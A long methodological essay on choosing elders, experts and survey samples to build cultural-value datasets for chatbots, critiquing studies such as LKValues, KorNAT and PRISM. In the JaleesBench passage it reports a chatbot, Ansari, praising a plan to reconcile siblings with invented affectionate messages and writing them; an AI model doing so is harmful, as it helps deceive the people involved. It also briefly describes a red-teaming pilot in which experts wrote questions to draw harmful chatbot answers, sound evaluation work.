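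For the school-fees case, the list might include the mediator, the elder who settles land disputes, the treasurer of the burial society and the teacher who chases unpaid fees. The treasurer may never have stated a rule about kin, but he knows who pays for whom. The list should also allow for what Tremblay calls "natural observers", people who have studied their neighbours all their lives and may hold no office.

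Tremblay judged informants by whether their accounts were consistent, how much they could tell him and how well they matched other people's accounts. When one man knew a surprising amount about the families in one part of the county, the researchers asked him how. He had raised funds there, reported for a newspaper and served on local government committees. A researcher can put the same question to an elder and record the answer, since "my uncle taught me" and "I sat on nine such cases" are different kinds of evidence. (Statistical methods can also estimate a person's knowledge from how far they agree with others.)

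The method is harder to use for values than for wealth. Tremblay could plan to check his informants' answers against a census, but there is no comparable record of whether a man ought to pay his cousin's fees. Impartial informants are also hard to find, because nearly everyone in a village has relatives there. The researcher will usually have to settle for knowing what each informant stands to gain or lose.

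### Appointment, nomination and referral

The quickest way to find participants is to describe the topic to the council and let it appoint the people it thinks suitable. This respects the village's own procedures and makes later approval easier, but it favours people on good terms with the council and people who will give visitors a respectable account of village life. When this happens, a few surnames dominate the list, and the interviews contain few cases in which the council got something wrong. It helps to ask the council for people in particular roles, and for at least one person who has argued with it.

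Researchers can also ask ordinary villagers to nominate people. The question should be narrow, such as "Whom would you go to if your family quarrelled over school fees?", because asking who is wise will mostly produce famous names. Nomination favours prominent people and those with many relatives.

In a referral chain, the researcher interviews one elder, asks him to recommend others, and does the same with each of them. This works well for finding people outsiders have never heard of, and an introduction from a friend makes it easier to talk. But it favours the friends, relatives and allies of whoever is interviewed first.

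Suppose the village has two clans, Hill and River, and Hill is larger. In Hill, a man with a wage pays for his father's brother's children. In River, that duty falls first on the children's mother's brother, so the man could put his own child ahead of them. The researcher asks 14 Hill adults and 6 River adults to name two elders each.

| Elder | Named by Hill adults (14) | Named by River adults (6) | Total |
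|---|---|---|---|
| Hill A | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Hill B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Hill C | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| River A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| River B | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If she had used a referral chain instead, she would probably have started with Hill A, who chairs the council. He recommends Hill B and Hill C, who recommend him and each other, so the chain ends after three interviews. All three elders say that the man must pay, and the record contains no sign that River has a different rule. If she had started with River A, who recommends River B and Hill A, she would have reached both clans.

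Real chains are rarely this closed, but a mostly closed chain can still miss River. If one referral in twenty crosses from Hill to River, ten referrals in a row will all stay within Hill about 60% of the time. She can spot the problem by mapping who recommended whom and checking whether the arrows keep leading back to the same few people. The usual remedy is to start several chains with people who don't know each other.

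Nomination works better here, but only if she counts within each clan. The three elders with the highest totals are all from Hill, so picking the top three would repeat the chain's mistake. All six River adults named River A, while only half of the Hill adults named Hill C. She should take the leading names from both clans and keep the two rules separate in the dataset.

To do that, she has to know that the clans exist and matter for this question. Tremblay recommends that researchers in an unfamiliar culture begin with long, wide-ranging interviews with a few people. They can then hold focused interviews with more informants, and only after that run a sample survey.

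### Professional credentials and open calls

Credentials are a convenient way to find practitioners, since a nursing register or a seminary can supply names. *Amplify Initiative* (van Liemt, Baguma and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot project of this kind that Google Research and the AI lab at Uganda's Makerere University ran in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. The team wanted people with local knowledge of sensitive subjects such as health, law and religion to write test questions that were likely to draw harmful answers from a chatbot.

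The team first chose subjects and topics that mattered in the region, then used these to decide what kinds of experts to recruit. For health, they looked for nurses, midwives, physicians and researchers. They defined an expert as someone with professional or academic expertise in the topic and, "if possible", practical experience of it. Someone who had only studied a subject could therefore qualify as an expert without being a practitioner.

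They used workshops and an Android app to train 259 people in how language models work, what harm the models might do in Africa, and how to write and label the questions. The app let people start writing only after they had completed the training. In the end, 155 experts, 54% of them women, produced 8,091 questions in seven languages.

Experienced professionals were hard to recruit because they were busy, so the team turned to younger practitioners with advanced degrees and at least three years' work experience. The quality of the questions dropped slightly, which Van Liemt and colleagues attribute to the older professionals' better grasp of how things work in practice. If that is right, relying on younger practitioners in a project on ethical values should cause a similar loss, and probably a larger one, because people tend to learn the exceptions to moral rules by handling cases.

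Selecting by credentials favours people with degrees, town dwellers and members of organised professions. More than 60% of the pilot's questions are in English, which may be a sign of this bias, and the team observed that many participants would have been more comfortable speaking than writing. The published examples of religious leaders' job titles are pastor and reverend father. Imams or shrine priests may also have taken part, but a builder who sees such a list in her own project has reason to check whether they did. Professionals may also have more to lose by speaking freely. Some participants in Uganda feared repercussions for writing questions about sexual orientation.

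The pilot is useful mainly as a model of recruitment, because its records are test questions and not moral judgements.

In an open call, the researcher advertises on local radio or at the clinic and screens whoever replies. This method favours people who have free time, need the fee or have a grievance. The bias will show if most applicants live near the road or describe their experience in phrases from the advertisement. Screening can add another bias. If she accepts only applicants who "know" that a man pays for his father's brother's children, she will reject everyone from River. It is safer to ask applicants what disputes they have dealt with and how those ended. But an open call is the best way to find people whom no council, neighbour or elder would have named.

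### Who gets left out

The other routes can miss women, among others. *Balancing Ethics and Culture*, a review of research ethics in Africa, includes work from rural Ghana in which people may ask a researcher to get approval first from the chief and elders, the head of the household or, for a married woman, her husband. Following this custom is polite and may be unavoidable, but it allows a husband to prevent his wife from explaining what wives owe their in-laws. Women may also be the village's main authorities on how a household divides its money. A dataset without them would misdescribe the tradition as well as the range of opinion.

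The place of the interview matters too. In *Alcohol misuse within different socio-ecologies in rural communities of Botswana*, the first author recalls that she couldn't interview village sub-chiefs until a day when she wasn't wearing trousers, because women may not wear them in the kgotla, the customary court. The dress rule doesn't keep women out, but a researcher who holds every interview in a court will mostly hear what people are willing to say there.

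Younger people, poor families and migrants are easy to miss because nobody regards them as experts. But the young migrant at the centre of the school-fees case may know things about the duty that the elders don't, such as how many people in his position send half the money and say nothing. A family that farms an elder's land knows how the rule works for people who can't safely refuse. A man the council once punished for not paying can probably give the best argument against the rule.

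Office-holders may also leave out unflattering facts. *HIV-sensitive social protection for unemployed and out-of-school young women in Botswana* describes workshops where young women and officers made separate maps of the barriers to support programmes. Improper behaviour by officers appeared on all the young women's maps, but on only one of the officers' maps. If the researchers had relied only on the officers as key informants, they would have largely missed the problem.

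Even the people a researcher reaches may not speak freely. *Easier said than done!*, an account of research on maternal deaths in Malawi, raises the possibility that people agreed to take part because their chiefs were present. Some interviewees criticised women's care only "off the record". A researcher can't put such remarks in a dataset without permission, but she should arrange private interviews if she hears them.

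She might reserve six of her twenty places for people whom no elder recommended. Six people are enough to show that an objection or an exception exists, but estimating how common a view is takes a probability sample. She might also label every record with the speaker's role, clan, sex and approximate age, unless those details would identify someone who wants to stay anonymous.

### How far to defer to elders

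Researchers can hear leaders without letting them answer for everyone by consulting them separately from other community members. Koloi-Keaikitse, Geller and colleagues (2021) did this in *Cultural Values and Beliefs of Selected Local Communities in Botswana* to learn what communities expected of researchers. They interviewed paramount chiefs individually and held separate focus groups in two ethnic communities, which produced a range of values and expectations about respectful and trustworthy behaviour. Nobody has to contradict a chief to his face, and the researchers can compare what chiefs and members each emphasise. Two communities are too few to describe the whole country, and focus groups don't measure how many people hold a view, but the separation would work equally well for the school-fees case.

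Suppose the elders say that the man must pay, while most younger villagers say that he needn't. One reason to defer to the elders is that they know more, having seen the rule applied to dozens of families and what happened when people ignored it. Another is self-government. If the village treats certain people as its authorities, it has already decided whom to ask, and an outsider who keeps looking until she finds younger people whose views she prefers is overruling that decision. Elders are also accountable in a way that anonymous raters aren't, because their neighbours will correct them if they misstate the custom.

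But elders have their own interests, since the rule about school fees helps keep money coming from relatives in the city. The young man has an interest too, because he would rather keep his wages. Their competing interests are a reason to record both accounts along with each person's stake, and not to let either side define the custom alone.

Another objection is that knowing a community well doesn't entitle anyone to represent it. *The role and influence of key informants in community-engaged research* (McKenna and Main, 2013) examines the difficulty of relying on key informants to do so. Defenders of the elders can point to an earlier study in rural Ghana, cited in *Easier said than done!*, where people joined research because they believed the chief would have refused permission if it weren't in their interest, not because they were afraid to disobey him. Such trust is a good reason to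 take a chief's permission seriously, but it doesn't show that people share his views on money or marriage.

The hardest objection to answer is that people can't contest an elder's ruling once it becomes training data. When an elder tells a man to pay, the man can plead poverty, ask another elder or come back next year. The training record is fixed, and a chatbot may repeat the ruling to someone who has none of these options. Recording the exceptions, the reasons and the date would help, but it wouldn't let that person contest the ruling.

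Deference to elders is most reasonable when researchers present the dataset only as a record of what the tradition holds, and when the people bound by a rule accept the elders' authority over it. It is much less reasonable when a rule mainly binds people who had no part in making it. In that case, the researcher can attribute the rule to the elders and record the objections beside it.

### Can writings replace people?

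A builder could avoid many of these problems by taking her standard from a tradition's writings. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), which tests whether chatbots give good counsel to Muslims, takes its standard from *Riyāḍ al-Ṣāliḥīn*, a thirteenth-century compilation by the scholar al-Nawawī. Each of its 372 chapters pairs a virtue or vice with verses from the Qur'an and reports of what the Prophet said or did. Kadous and Olsen used a language model to help identify chapters that would test the same thing, and reduced the set to 140 scenarios. Two other language models then graded the chatbots' advice against the texts for each scenario.

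They chose this book because Muslims of different legal schools read and accept it, which keeps current disputes among scholars out of the test. Readers can also look up every passage, and the builder doesn't depend on a council's list or referrals from friends. A published text raises fewer permission problems than an elder's private knowledge. Where believers treat a text as binding, it is strong evidence of what their tradition holds.

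But someone still has to decide which passage applies. In one scenario, a user wants to reconcile two estranged siblings by telling each of them affectionate things the other never said. Ansari, a chatbot built for Muslims, found a genuine teaching that permits a benevolent untruth to make peace, praised the plan and wrote the false messages. Google's Gemini, using a one-page guide with a rule against inventing quotes, refused and wrote truthful messages instead. Ansari's answer got the lowest grade, and Kadous and Olsen describe it as misapplying a real text.

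They may be right, but a scholar might side with Ansari. The teaching permits some untruths, but whether it covers invented messages depends on how jurists have understood its limits. Kadous and Olsen acknowledge that scholars haven't formally reviewed the scenarios or the choice of texts, and that such a review must come before any claim about what Muslims ought to do.

In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to seven religious traditions and a secular one, with 555 scenarios. Language models drafted the material from each tradition's texts under the team's direction. Reviewers who knew the tradition audited three of the eight sets, those for Sunni Islam, Judaism and Roman Catholicism. The paper describes this as an audit by the team itself, and Kadous reviewed the Sunni set.

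In these audits, the reviewer reads the source, a guide to good counsel and a sample of ten scenarios. The review of the Jewish set, which has 48 scenarios, led to corrections in the guide and in the grading instructions for four scenarios. If all four were in the sample, the same error rate would affect about 15 of the other 38. The corrections hardly changed the chatbots' average scores, which suggests that such errors matter less for ranking chatbots than for using the instructions as a statement of Jewish ethics.

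Protestantism was harder to handle, because Protestants share a Bible but have no agreed way of reading it. The team first used one guide for six families of churches. On a scale from −1 to +1, chatbots given the guide averaged +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on Methodist ones. The team concluded that the test was measuring which church the guide resembled.

They then had a language model answer 50 pastoral questions once for each of seven Protestant traditions, using only the texts that tradition considers authoritative. The practical advice was the same for 78% of the questions and differed in substance for 16%. The final set contains 36 questions on which the seven agreed and omits the disputed ones. The disputed subjects included the use of force, oaths, and rules about money and the household. A Protestant version of the school-fees case could easily have been among the dropped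 questions. Models from a single family both wrote and compared the answers, so even the 78% figure needs checking by members of these churches.

Living interpreters can say which texts matter most, which rules people no longer apply and what to do when two duties conflict. They also know which questions to ask. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether chatbots mention religion when they answer everyday moral questions. They used a language model to help pick questions from real conversations, but worried that it would overlook subjects it didn't connect with religion, so they asked partners from faith communities for more questions. The questions on Judaism included one about dress codes at work. For their baseline, they asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they expected religion to come up, which measures Americans'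 expectations rather than the teachings of any tradition.

If a tradition has a written source that its members accept, that source is a sensible place to start, as long as practitioners check how the builder has applied it. The village has no such source, so the researcher has to rely on people.

### When to stop recruiting

Researchers usually stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new. In the school-fees case, "new" would mean a rule, an exception or a reason that nobody had mentioned before. The researcher should define this in advance and keep a running count. She might decide to interview at least ten people and then stop once three interviews in a row add nothing new.

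The number of people needed depends on how the researcher chose them and what she asks. The Center for Rural Health's *Technical Assistance* page describes interviews with about 15 to 25 key informants for a hospital's community assessment, and recommends spreading them across healthcare, business and agriculture, education, government and religion. Tremblay found that some informants had told him everything relevant after one interview, while he met another regularly for three months. The researcher therefore has to consider whether she has learned everything relevant from each person as well as whether she has interviewed enough people.

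Three interviews that turn up nothing new are weak evidence that nothing is missing. If one elder in five knows that the duty lapses when the cousin's father has land to sell, three elders will all fail to mention it about half the time. To have a 95% chance of hearing about the exception, the researcher would need 14 interviews, or 29 if only one elder in ten knows it. These figures assume that she picks elders independently and that anyone who knows the exception will mention it. She can avoid the problem in a village with twenty elders by interviewing all of them, but that isn't possible for a tradition or profession spread across a region.

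Saturation applies only to the kind of people she has been recruiting. The three Hill elders repeated one another, and she could have interviewed every other elder in Hill without hearing of River's rule. She should apply the test separately in each clan, and to men and women within it, and then look for a few people who are likely to disagree. The result also depends on how finely she sorts the answers. If she codes every reply as "pay" or "don't pay", she will reach saturation within a few interviews and miss most of the reasons.

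Interviews can reach saturation even if everyone has chosen to withhold the same knowledge. The researcher should publish the dataset with the number of people she found by each route, the number who declined, and the number of interviews she did after hearing the last new rule or exception.

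## Sampling community members and testing a claim to represent them

Elders can tell the researcher what the village's custom requires of the man with the school fees, but not how many villagers agree with it. To find that out, she has to ask ordinary members, and how she chooses them determines what she can claim about the villagers she didn't ask.

### Populations, frames and samples

A population is all the people a claim is about. "The village" might mean the 400 adults who live there, or those 400 plus 100 more who work in the city and send money home. Suppose 55% of the residents think the man must pay, but only 25% of the people in the city do. Then 220 of the 400 residents think he must pay, which is a majority, but only 245 of all 500 adults do, which is a minority. A reader who sees only "what the village thinks" can't tell which population the researcher means.

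The population that matters for a chatbot may be its future users. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a group of MIT students and a group of professionals from India to try out a chatbot that teaches history and work out which qualities its answers should have. The Indian group put more weight on religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group on slavery and Indigenous history. Soni and colleagues say that they didn't sample either group to be representative, and that a full project should recruit teachers, students and others with a stake in the tool.

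The researcher also needs a sampling frame, the list or procedure she draws people from, such as an electoral roll, a household map or a set of telephone numbers. Anyone missing from the frame has no chance of selection, however large the sample. An incomplete roll therefore leaves the same kind of gap in the results as villages that refuse to take part.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A lottery of all 400 adults is the simplest kind. The chances needn't be equal. The researcher could draw adults from the smaller River clan at twice the rate of Hill adults, to hear from enough of them, and then count each River answer half as much. Because she knows the chances, she can calculate how far her result is likely to be from the true figure. This design gives the best support for a claim about opinion, though refusals weaken it.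 If half the people she draws won't answer, her sample depends partly on who was willing to take part.

In a quota sample, the researcher sets a target for each category, such as 50 men and 50 women, and recruits whoever is convenient until each target is met. The sample then matches the population on those traits, but it matches on opinion only if participants within each category think like non-participants. The design does not guarantee this.

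A volunteer sample consists of whoever answers an invitation. It supports claims about those people, but it cannot establish what percentage of the population holds a view. It can also show that rewording a question changes the answers, if the researcher assigns the wordings at random.

### 205 volunteers and 21.8 million people

Muthugala and colleagues used a volunteer sample to decide which values count as Sri Lankan in their LKValues datasets. They began with 51 candidate values. Some came from international questionnaires such as the World Values Survey, and 15 came from suggestions by seven chatbots. They then ran a 41-question online survey for 30 days in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They had hoped for 385 respondents and got 205. They kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed and used them as the labels for their training corpus and test.

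Each value came with a margin of error, calculated as

MOE = z × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where *p* is the share who endorse the value, *n* is the number of answers, *N* is the population and *z* depends on the confidence level. Muthugala and colleagues chose a level of 85%, for which *z* is 1.44. This means that if someone drew many random samples of the same size, the interval around the result would contain the true figure about 85 times in 100.

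With 205 answers and an even split, the margin of error is 5.0 percentage points at 85% confidence and 6.8 points at the more usual 95%. The 385 respondents they had hoped for would have given 5.0 points at 95%, so a reader who looks only at the width of the margins won't notice the shortfall. The confidence level matters more when there are many values. Even with a perfect random sample, seven or eight of 51 intervals would on average miss the true figure at 85% confidence, compared with two or three at 95%.

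The second square root in the formula is the finite population correction, which reduces the margin when a sample includes a large share of the population. If the researcher interviewed 205 of her village's 400 adults, the correction would cut her 95% margin from 6.8 points to 4.8. For Sri Lanka's population of 21,781,800, the correction multiplies the margin by 0.999995, so it stays at about 6.8 points.

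Margins of error grow quickly in subgroups. A sample of 20 people has a margin of about 22 points at 95% confidence. The Sri Lankan sample included 162 Sinhalese respondents and three Burghers, members of a small community with European ancestry. If all three Burghers endorsed a value, the formula would give a margin of zero, because *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is 1. But three out of three in a random sample is consistent with as few as 29% of the community endorsing that value.

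Some of the published subgroup margins also look wrong. For spirituality, the table gives a margin of 5.02 points for all respondents but only 4.35 for the 85 men among them. The formula gives about 7.7 for 85 men. A likely explanation is that spirituality had several questions and the calculation treated each man's answers as coming from different people.

### What the margin leaves out

All of these margins are valid only if chance alone decided who took part. In an online survey, people choose whether to answer, and their reasons may be connected with their values. Someone who cares about national culture, or who has a friend at the university, is more likely to spend 20 minutes answering.

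Suppose 45% of a country endorses a value, and people who endorse it are one and a half times as likely to answer the survey as people who don't. The survey will then show about 55% support, and the value will pass a test that requires a majority. Even with 205,000 respondents, the survey will still show about 55%, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points.

The same arithmetic can be done in reverse to show how much response rates would have to differ for a survey's conclusion to be wrong. In the Sri Lankan survey, 52.7% endorsed justice. If supporters of justice were only about 1.1 times as likely to respond as other people, the true figure would be 50%. For respect for elders, which 97.4% endorsed, supporters would have to be 37 times as likely to respond. The last column of this table gives the ratio needed for eight of the values. For values that failed the test, the ratio is the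 response rate of people who rejected the value divided by that of everyone else.

| Value | Endorsed | Margin at 85% | Margin at 95% | Kept | Response ratio that puts the true figure at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for elders | 97.4% | 1.6 | 2.2 | yes | 37 |
| Modesty | 62.5% | 5.0 | 6.8 | yes | 1.7 |
| Belonging | 55.9% | 5.0 | 6.8 | yes | 1.3 |
| Justice | 52.7% | 5.1 | 7.0 | yes | 1.1 |
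| Equality | 52.5% | 5.1 | 6.9 | yes | 1.1 |
| Community | 46.9% | 5.1 | 6.9 | no | 1.1 |
| Wealth | 46.0% | 5.2 | 7.1 | no | 1.2 |
| Democracy | 10.7% | 3.2 | 4.4 | no | 8.3 |

Sampling error alone leaves equality, justice, community and wealth undecided, because their 85% confidence intervals include 50%. At 95% confidence, the intervals for belonging, spirituality and social standing also include 50%. Self-selection could have a much larger effect. If people who endorse a value were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, or half as likely, which is not extreme for an online survey, the results could reverse for 17 of the 51 values, ten that passed and seven that failed.

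However, 14 values had more than 90% support, and these would remain majority values unless supporters were over ten times as likely to respond as non-supporters. It is reasonable to believe that most Sri Lankans value politeness, hospitality and family. But most people in most countries probably do too, so the survey's most reliable results are also the least informative for a model. Muthugala and colleagues partly accept this, saying they don't claim the values are unique to Sri Lanka.

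The margins of error also don't account for how the question was asked. Only 7.9% of respondents endorsed "anti-corruption", with a margin of 2.7 points, while 92% endorsed accountability. It is hard to believe that so few Sri Lankans object to corruption. Muthugala and colleagues found a similar problem with political freedom, which many people rated as unimportant when they saw the term but supported when they read a scenario about it. They therefore warn against treating the low scores as a direct measure of how much society cares about these values. The 2.7-point margin shows only how precisely the survey estimates the way people like these respondents would answer that question, and their answers may not reflect what they value.

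The majority rule doesn't seem to have been applied consistently, either. The published keyword list for building the corpus should cover only the 40 retained values, but it includes eight values that fell short of half, among them peace (32%) and cooperation (22%). One sample test question also has "peace" as its value.

### Approval by five people

Muthugala and colleagues consulted five Sri Lankans from different demographic groups to check representativeness, and all five approved. The researchers present this as support for face validity, meaning that the material looks reasonable to people who inspect it.

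Five people can catch an obvious mistake, such as a question that makes no sense in Tamil, but they can't establish much about a country. If 30% of Sri Lankans would have objected, five people chosen at random would still all approve about one time in six. Unanimous approval from five is compatible with true approval of only 55%. Approval of a questionnaire or a list of values also doesn't show that the 205 respondents resemble the rest of the country. Checking that would require evidence about the people who didn't respond.

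Muthugala and colleagues are franker in their limitations section than in their abstract, which refers to "majority-endorsed societal values". They acknowledge that the respondents were volunteers and that the subgroups were unequal in size, which limits any claim about what particular groups prefer. They add that a majority rule may exclude values that are important but less widely shared, or that divide people. Elsewhere they warn that the 40 values aren't a complete list and hold only under the study's sampling and measurement conditions. Tamil speakers could take the survey, but the first release has no Tamil training data or test questions, and readers are told not to treat it as fully covering Tamil-speaking settings.

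Even so, the paper concludes that the values apply to Sri Lanka because citizens consistently endorsed them. The data show only that more than half of the 205 people who chose to answer an online survey endorsed these values as the survey presented them.

### Weighting and its price

When a sample contains too many people from one group, a researcher can give their answers less weight and other people's answers more. Suppose a country has two groups, one living in towns and the other in the countryside, and 70% of the researcher's 205 responses come from the towns.

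| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | Endorse the value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (towns) | 20% | 70% | 70% | 0.20/0.70 = 0.29 |
| B (countryside) | 80% | 30% | 40% | 0.80/0.30 = 2.67 |

The raw result is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%, but the true figure is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. Without weights, the researcher would report majority support for a value that most people don't endorse. Weighting corrects the error as long as her respondents are typical of their groups.

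The price is a less precise estimate. Each of the 61 or so rural respondents now counts about nine times as much as someone from a town, so the result depends mainly on those 61 people. A common formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, expresses this as an effective sample size, the size of an unweighted random sample that would be about equally precise:

n<sub>eff</sub> = (Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size here is 205/(0.7 × 0.29² + 0.3 × 2.67²), or about 94. This raises the margin of error at 95% confidence from 6.8 points to about 10, so publishing the weighted percentage with the unweighted margin overstates its precision.

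Weighting is worthwhile in this example because it removes an error of 15 points. It would not be worthwhile if the two groups hardly differed. If 45% of townspeople and 40% of rural people endorsed the value, the raw figure would be only 2.5 points too high, but weighting would still reduce precision by about the same amount. Weighting on a trait that has little to do with the value mostly adds noise.

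Weighting also can't correct for respondents who are untypical of their group. Rural people who answer an online survey may be younger, richer or more often in town than their neighbours. If 55% of them endorse the value instead of 40%, the weighted result is 58%, which is another false majority.

### A much larger survey in South Korea

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,174 South Korean adults for *KorNAT*, a test of whether language models share the country's social values. They had a language model draft 4,000 questions from recent news, then had people revise the questions. One question was whether the authorities should publish the movements of patients with monkeypox, as they did with Covid-19 patients. Respondents chose from five answers between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The team discarded all answers from people who failed trick questions or contradicted themselves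 on reworded versions of the same question.

Nobody answered all 4,000 questions. Respondents averaged 152 each, which left about 219 answers per question, roughly the number of people in the Sri Lankan survey. Lee and colleagues report an average error bound of 5.5 points. Their calculation treats the answers as a random sample and assumes that they split evenly among the five options. For an option that half of the respondents choose, the same method gives 6.8 points.

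The team recruited its sample through an online survey platform, separately for each combination of age group and gender. The sample was still 63% female. The team paid older respondents more than twice as much per question as people in their twenties and thirties, but people aged 60 and over still made up 11.5% of the sample, compared with 20% in the population figures the team used.

Lee and colleagues therefore weighted the answers by age, gender, education, region and income, and they published the weights. The income weights range from 0.44 for people in the lowest bracket to 19.40 for those earning over 100 million won a year. The survey had only 58 people in that top bracket, and they give about two of the 219 answers to a typical question. After weighting by income, those two answers account for nearly 18% of the result.

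By Kish's formula, the income weights alone reduce 219 answers to an effective sample of about 45, if the people who answered a given question have the same mix of incomes as the whole sample. The 95% margin of error is then about 15 points, and the other weights would usually widen it further. The 5.5-point bound doesn't reflect this because it is based on the number of answers before weighting.

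One of the weights is also hard to explain. Respondents with only elementary schooling have a weight of 22.74, but according to the paper's tables they make up 0.55% of the sample and 2.34% of the population, which implies a weight of about 4.

The errors partly cancel out over 4,000 questions, so weighting barely changes a model's average score. When Lee and colleagues grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, Google's PaLM-2 scored 0.531 before weighting and 0.532 after it. The data are therefore much better for comparing models than for stating what South Koreans think about any one question. A builder who turned single questions into training records would be relying on the survey's least reliable results.

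The dataset also passed a quality review by a body that assesses datasets for the South Korean government. The review is evidence of careful work but not of authorisation, because the reviewers weren't deciding on behalf of South Koreans which values a model should have.

### Telephone quotas and census matching

Online recruitment misses people who don't use the internet. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 410 people by telephone, so nobody had to read or type. The participants lived in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with at least 100 in each country, and were interviewed in their preferred languages. The team worked with two organisations based in the region. It set quotas for the main ethnic groups in each country, and participants came from 56 ethnic groups in all. The sexes were nearly balanced, and ages ranged from 18 to over 65.

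The project collected stereotypes rather than values. Participants described what people in their country say about various groups, and how common and how offensive each statement is. This required a wide range of people more than exact proportions, and a balanced sample is a sensible way to get that range. If someone used the same design to measure opinion, 100 people per country would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if the selection were random. The 56 ethnic groups would average seven people each, with margins of about 37 points.

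Verma and colleagues say that they left out many smaller ethnic groups and may have missed people in remote areas without a phone or a reliable connection, whom they suggest interviewing in person. In the school-fees case, the researcher would need to interview people both in person and by phone, because home visits would miss the man in the city and phone calls would miss a poor aunt with no phone.

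For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a preference dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. For Britain and the United States, they obtained samples of about 300 people each that matched simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to give each region a similar share of participants and a balance of men and women where possible.

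Kirk and colleagues call the British and American samples "census-representative" and explain that 300 was the minimum for a "statistical guarantee of representativeness". A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, but everyone in this pool had already signed up to do online studies in English, and recruiting more people from it would not remove that selection. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on fine-tuning models to individual preferences, describes the samples more exactly, as matched to quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Even on those traits, Kirk and colleagues found some differences from recent census data, which they could only partly correct. They also acknowledge that the full sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

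The average of all 1,500 PRISM participants doesn't describe any real population. But PRISM links every rating to a coded identity and a detailed profile, including a short statement of values in the participant's own words, so later users can take only the British sample or choose different weights. The Sri Lankan and Korean teams could have made this possible too by releasing each person's answers. In a village of 400, though, such a profile would often be enough to identify someone.

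Another proposal is to choose raters by sortition, a lottery with quotas that some governments use for citizens' assemblies. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition to the people whose preferences train a model, replacing an ad hoc pool with either the selected panel or equivalent weights. A lottery is fairer than letting a company pick the raters, but if everyone in it has volunteered to rate chatbots, it can only choose among those volunteers.

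### Does a balance of demographics give a balance of values?

Quotas and weights are based on the assumption that a sample with the right ages, sexes and ethnic groups will also contain the right mix of values. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few direct tests of this assumption with people who label data for AI.

Lo and colleagues asked 57 people (30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers) to judge YouTube comments about celebrities in public controversies. Each person also completed a 30-item questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers found no statistically significant correlations between people's scores on these five concerns and their gender, age or participant type.

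They then grouped people by their moral scores alone. One group of 41 people gave less importance to loyalty, authority and purity than the other group of 16. The two groups judged comments about some of the celebrities differently. Selecting equal numbers of men and women would therefore not have ensured a balance between the two moral outlooks, which affected the labels.

Lo and colleagues found no link between demographics and moral profile, but this doesn't show that no link exists, because the study had only 57 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to count as significant, and the study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three. The second group contained 32% of the women and 20% of the men, a gap of 12 points with a margin of error of about 24. The study provides almost no evidence about older people, since only three participants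 belonged to a generation older than the millennials. Lo and colleagues recruited people in Europe who were interested in the subject, and they note that the pool wasn't balanced.

The Korean data allow a second check with far more people. Lee and colleagues measured how much two groups' answers differed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average difference was 0.111 between men and women, and 0.190 between people in their twenties and people over 60. Even if the groups thought alike, small samples would produce differences of about 0.09 for gender and 0.14 for age. So gender seems to have had very little to do with opinions on these issues, and age somewhat more. In PRISM, too, people's backgrounds had some influence on what they chose to discuss with a chatbot, but every topic drew a wide mix of people.

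This evidence suggests that the usual demographic traits are often only weakly related to values. A trait that correlates at 0.2 with a value accounts for only 4% of the variation in it. Matching the sample on that trait leaves the other 96% to depend on how people came to take part. The sortition paper likewise describes quotas as "imperfect proxies for values".

The school-fees case shows how a balanced sample can mislead. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women in the village think the man must pay. The researcher recruits 50 men and 50 women through the burial society, because its treasurer has everyone's phone number. People who join a burial society tend to take duties to kin seriously, and 70% of her sample say he must pay. The sample matches the village's split of men and women, so every weight is 1 and her estimate stays at 70% instead of moving towards the true 40%.

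Quotas are still useful. If she had left out the River clan, she would have missed everyone who grew up with a different rule. But researchers tend to balance the traits that a census records, whether or not they matter to the question. For school fees, clan probably matters more than sex, and having children at school or receiving money from a relative in the city may too. She can ask about these in a minute, and her interviews with the elders should already have suggested which ones matter.

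### Testing whether a sample is representative

A researcher can test her sample by including a question whose answer she already knows for the whole population. The question should be closely related to the subject, and she shouldn't use it to set quotas or weights. Suppose the clinic's household survey shows that 30% of the village's adults receive money from a relative in the city. If 60% of her respondents do, the sample is skewed on something that probably affects what they think about school fees. A national project could use a question from a good random survey. A large gap is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, though a close match on one question doesn't prove that the answers to the others are sound.

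A better test is to go back to people who didn't respond. Suppose the researcher invites all 400 adults to answer, and 100 do, of whom 70% say the man must pay. She draws 40 of the other 300 by lottery and visits them at home as often as necessary. All 40 answer, and 45% of them say he must pay. Her estimate for the village is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 45%, or 51%, with a margin of about 11 points. The volunteers alone would have given her 70%, and she learned more about the village from the 40 difficult interviews than she could have from several hundred more volunteers.

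When neither test is possible, she can publish the response ratio that would overturn each finding, as in the table for Sri Lanka. Readers can then judge whether a ratio of, say, 1.1 is plausible. She should also publish the sampling frame, the number of people she invited, the number who answered, and the effective sample size for each weighted figure.

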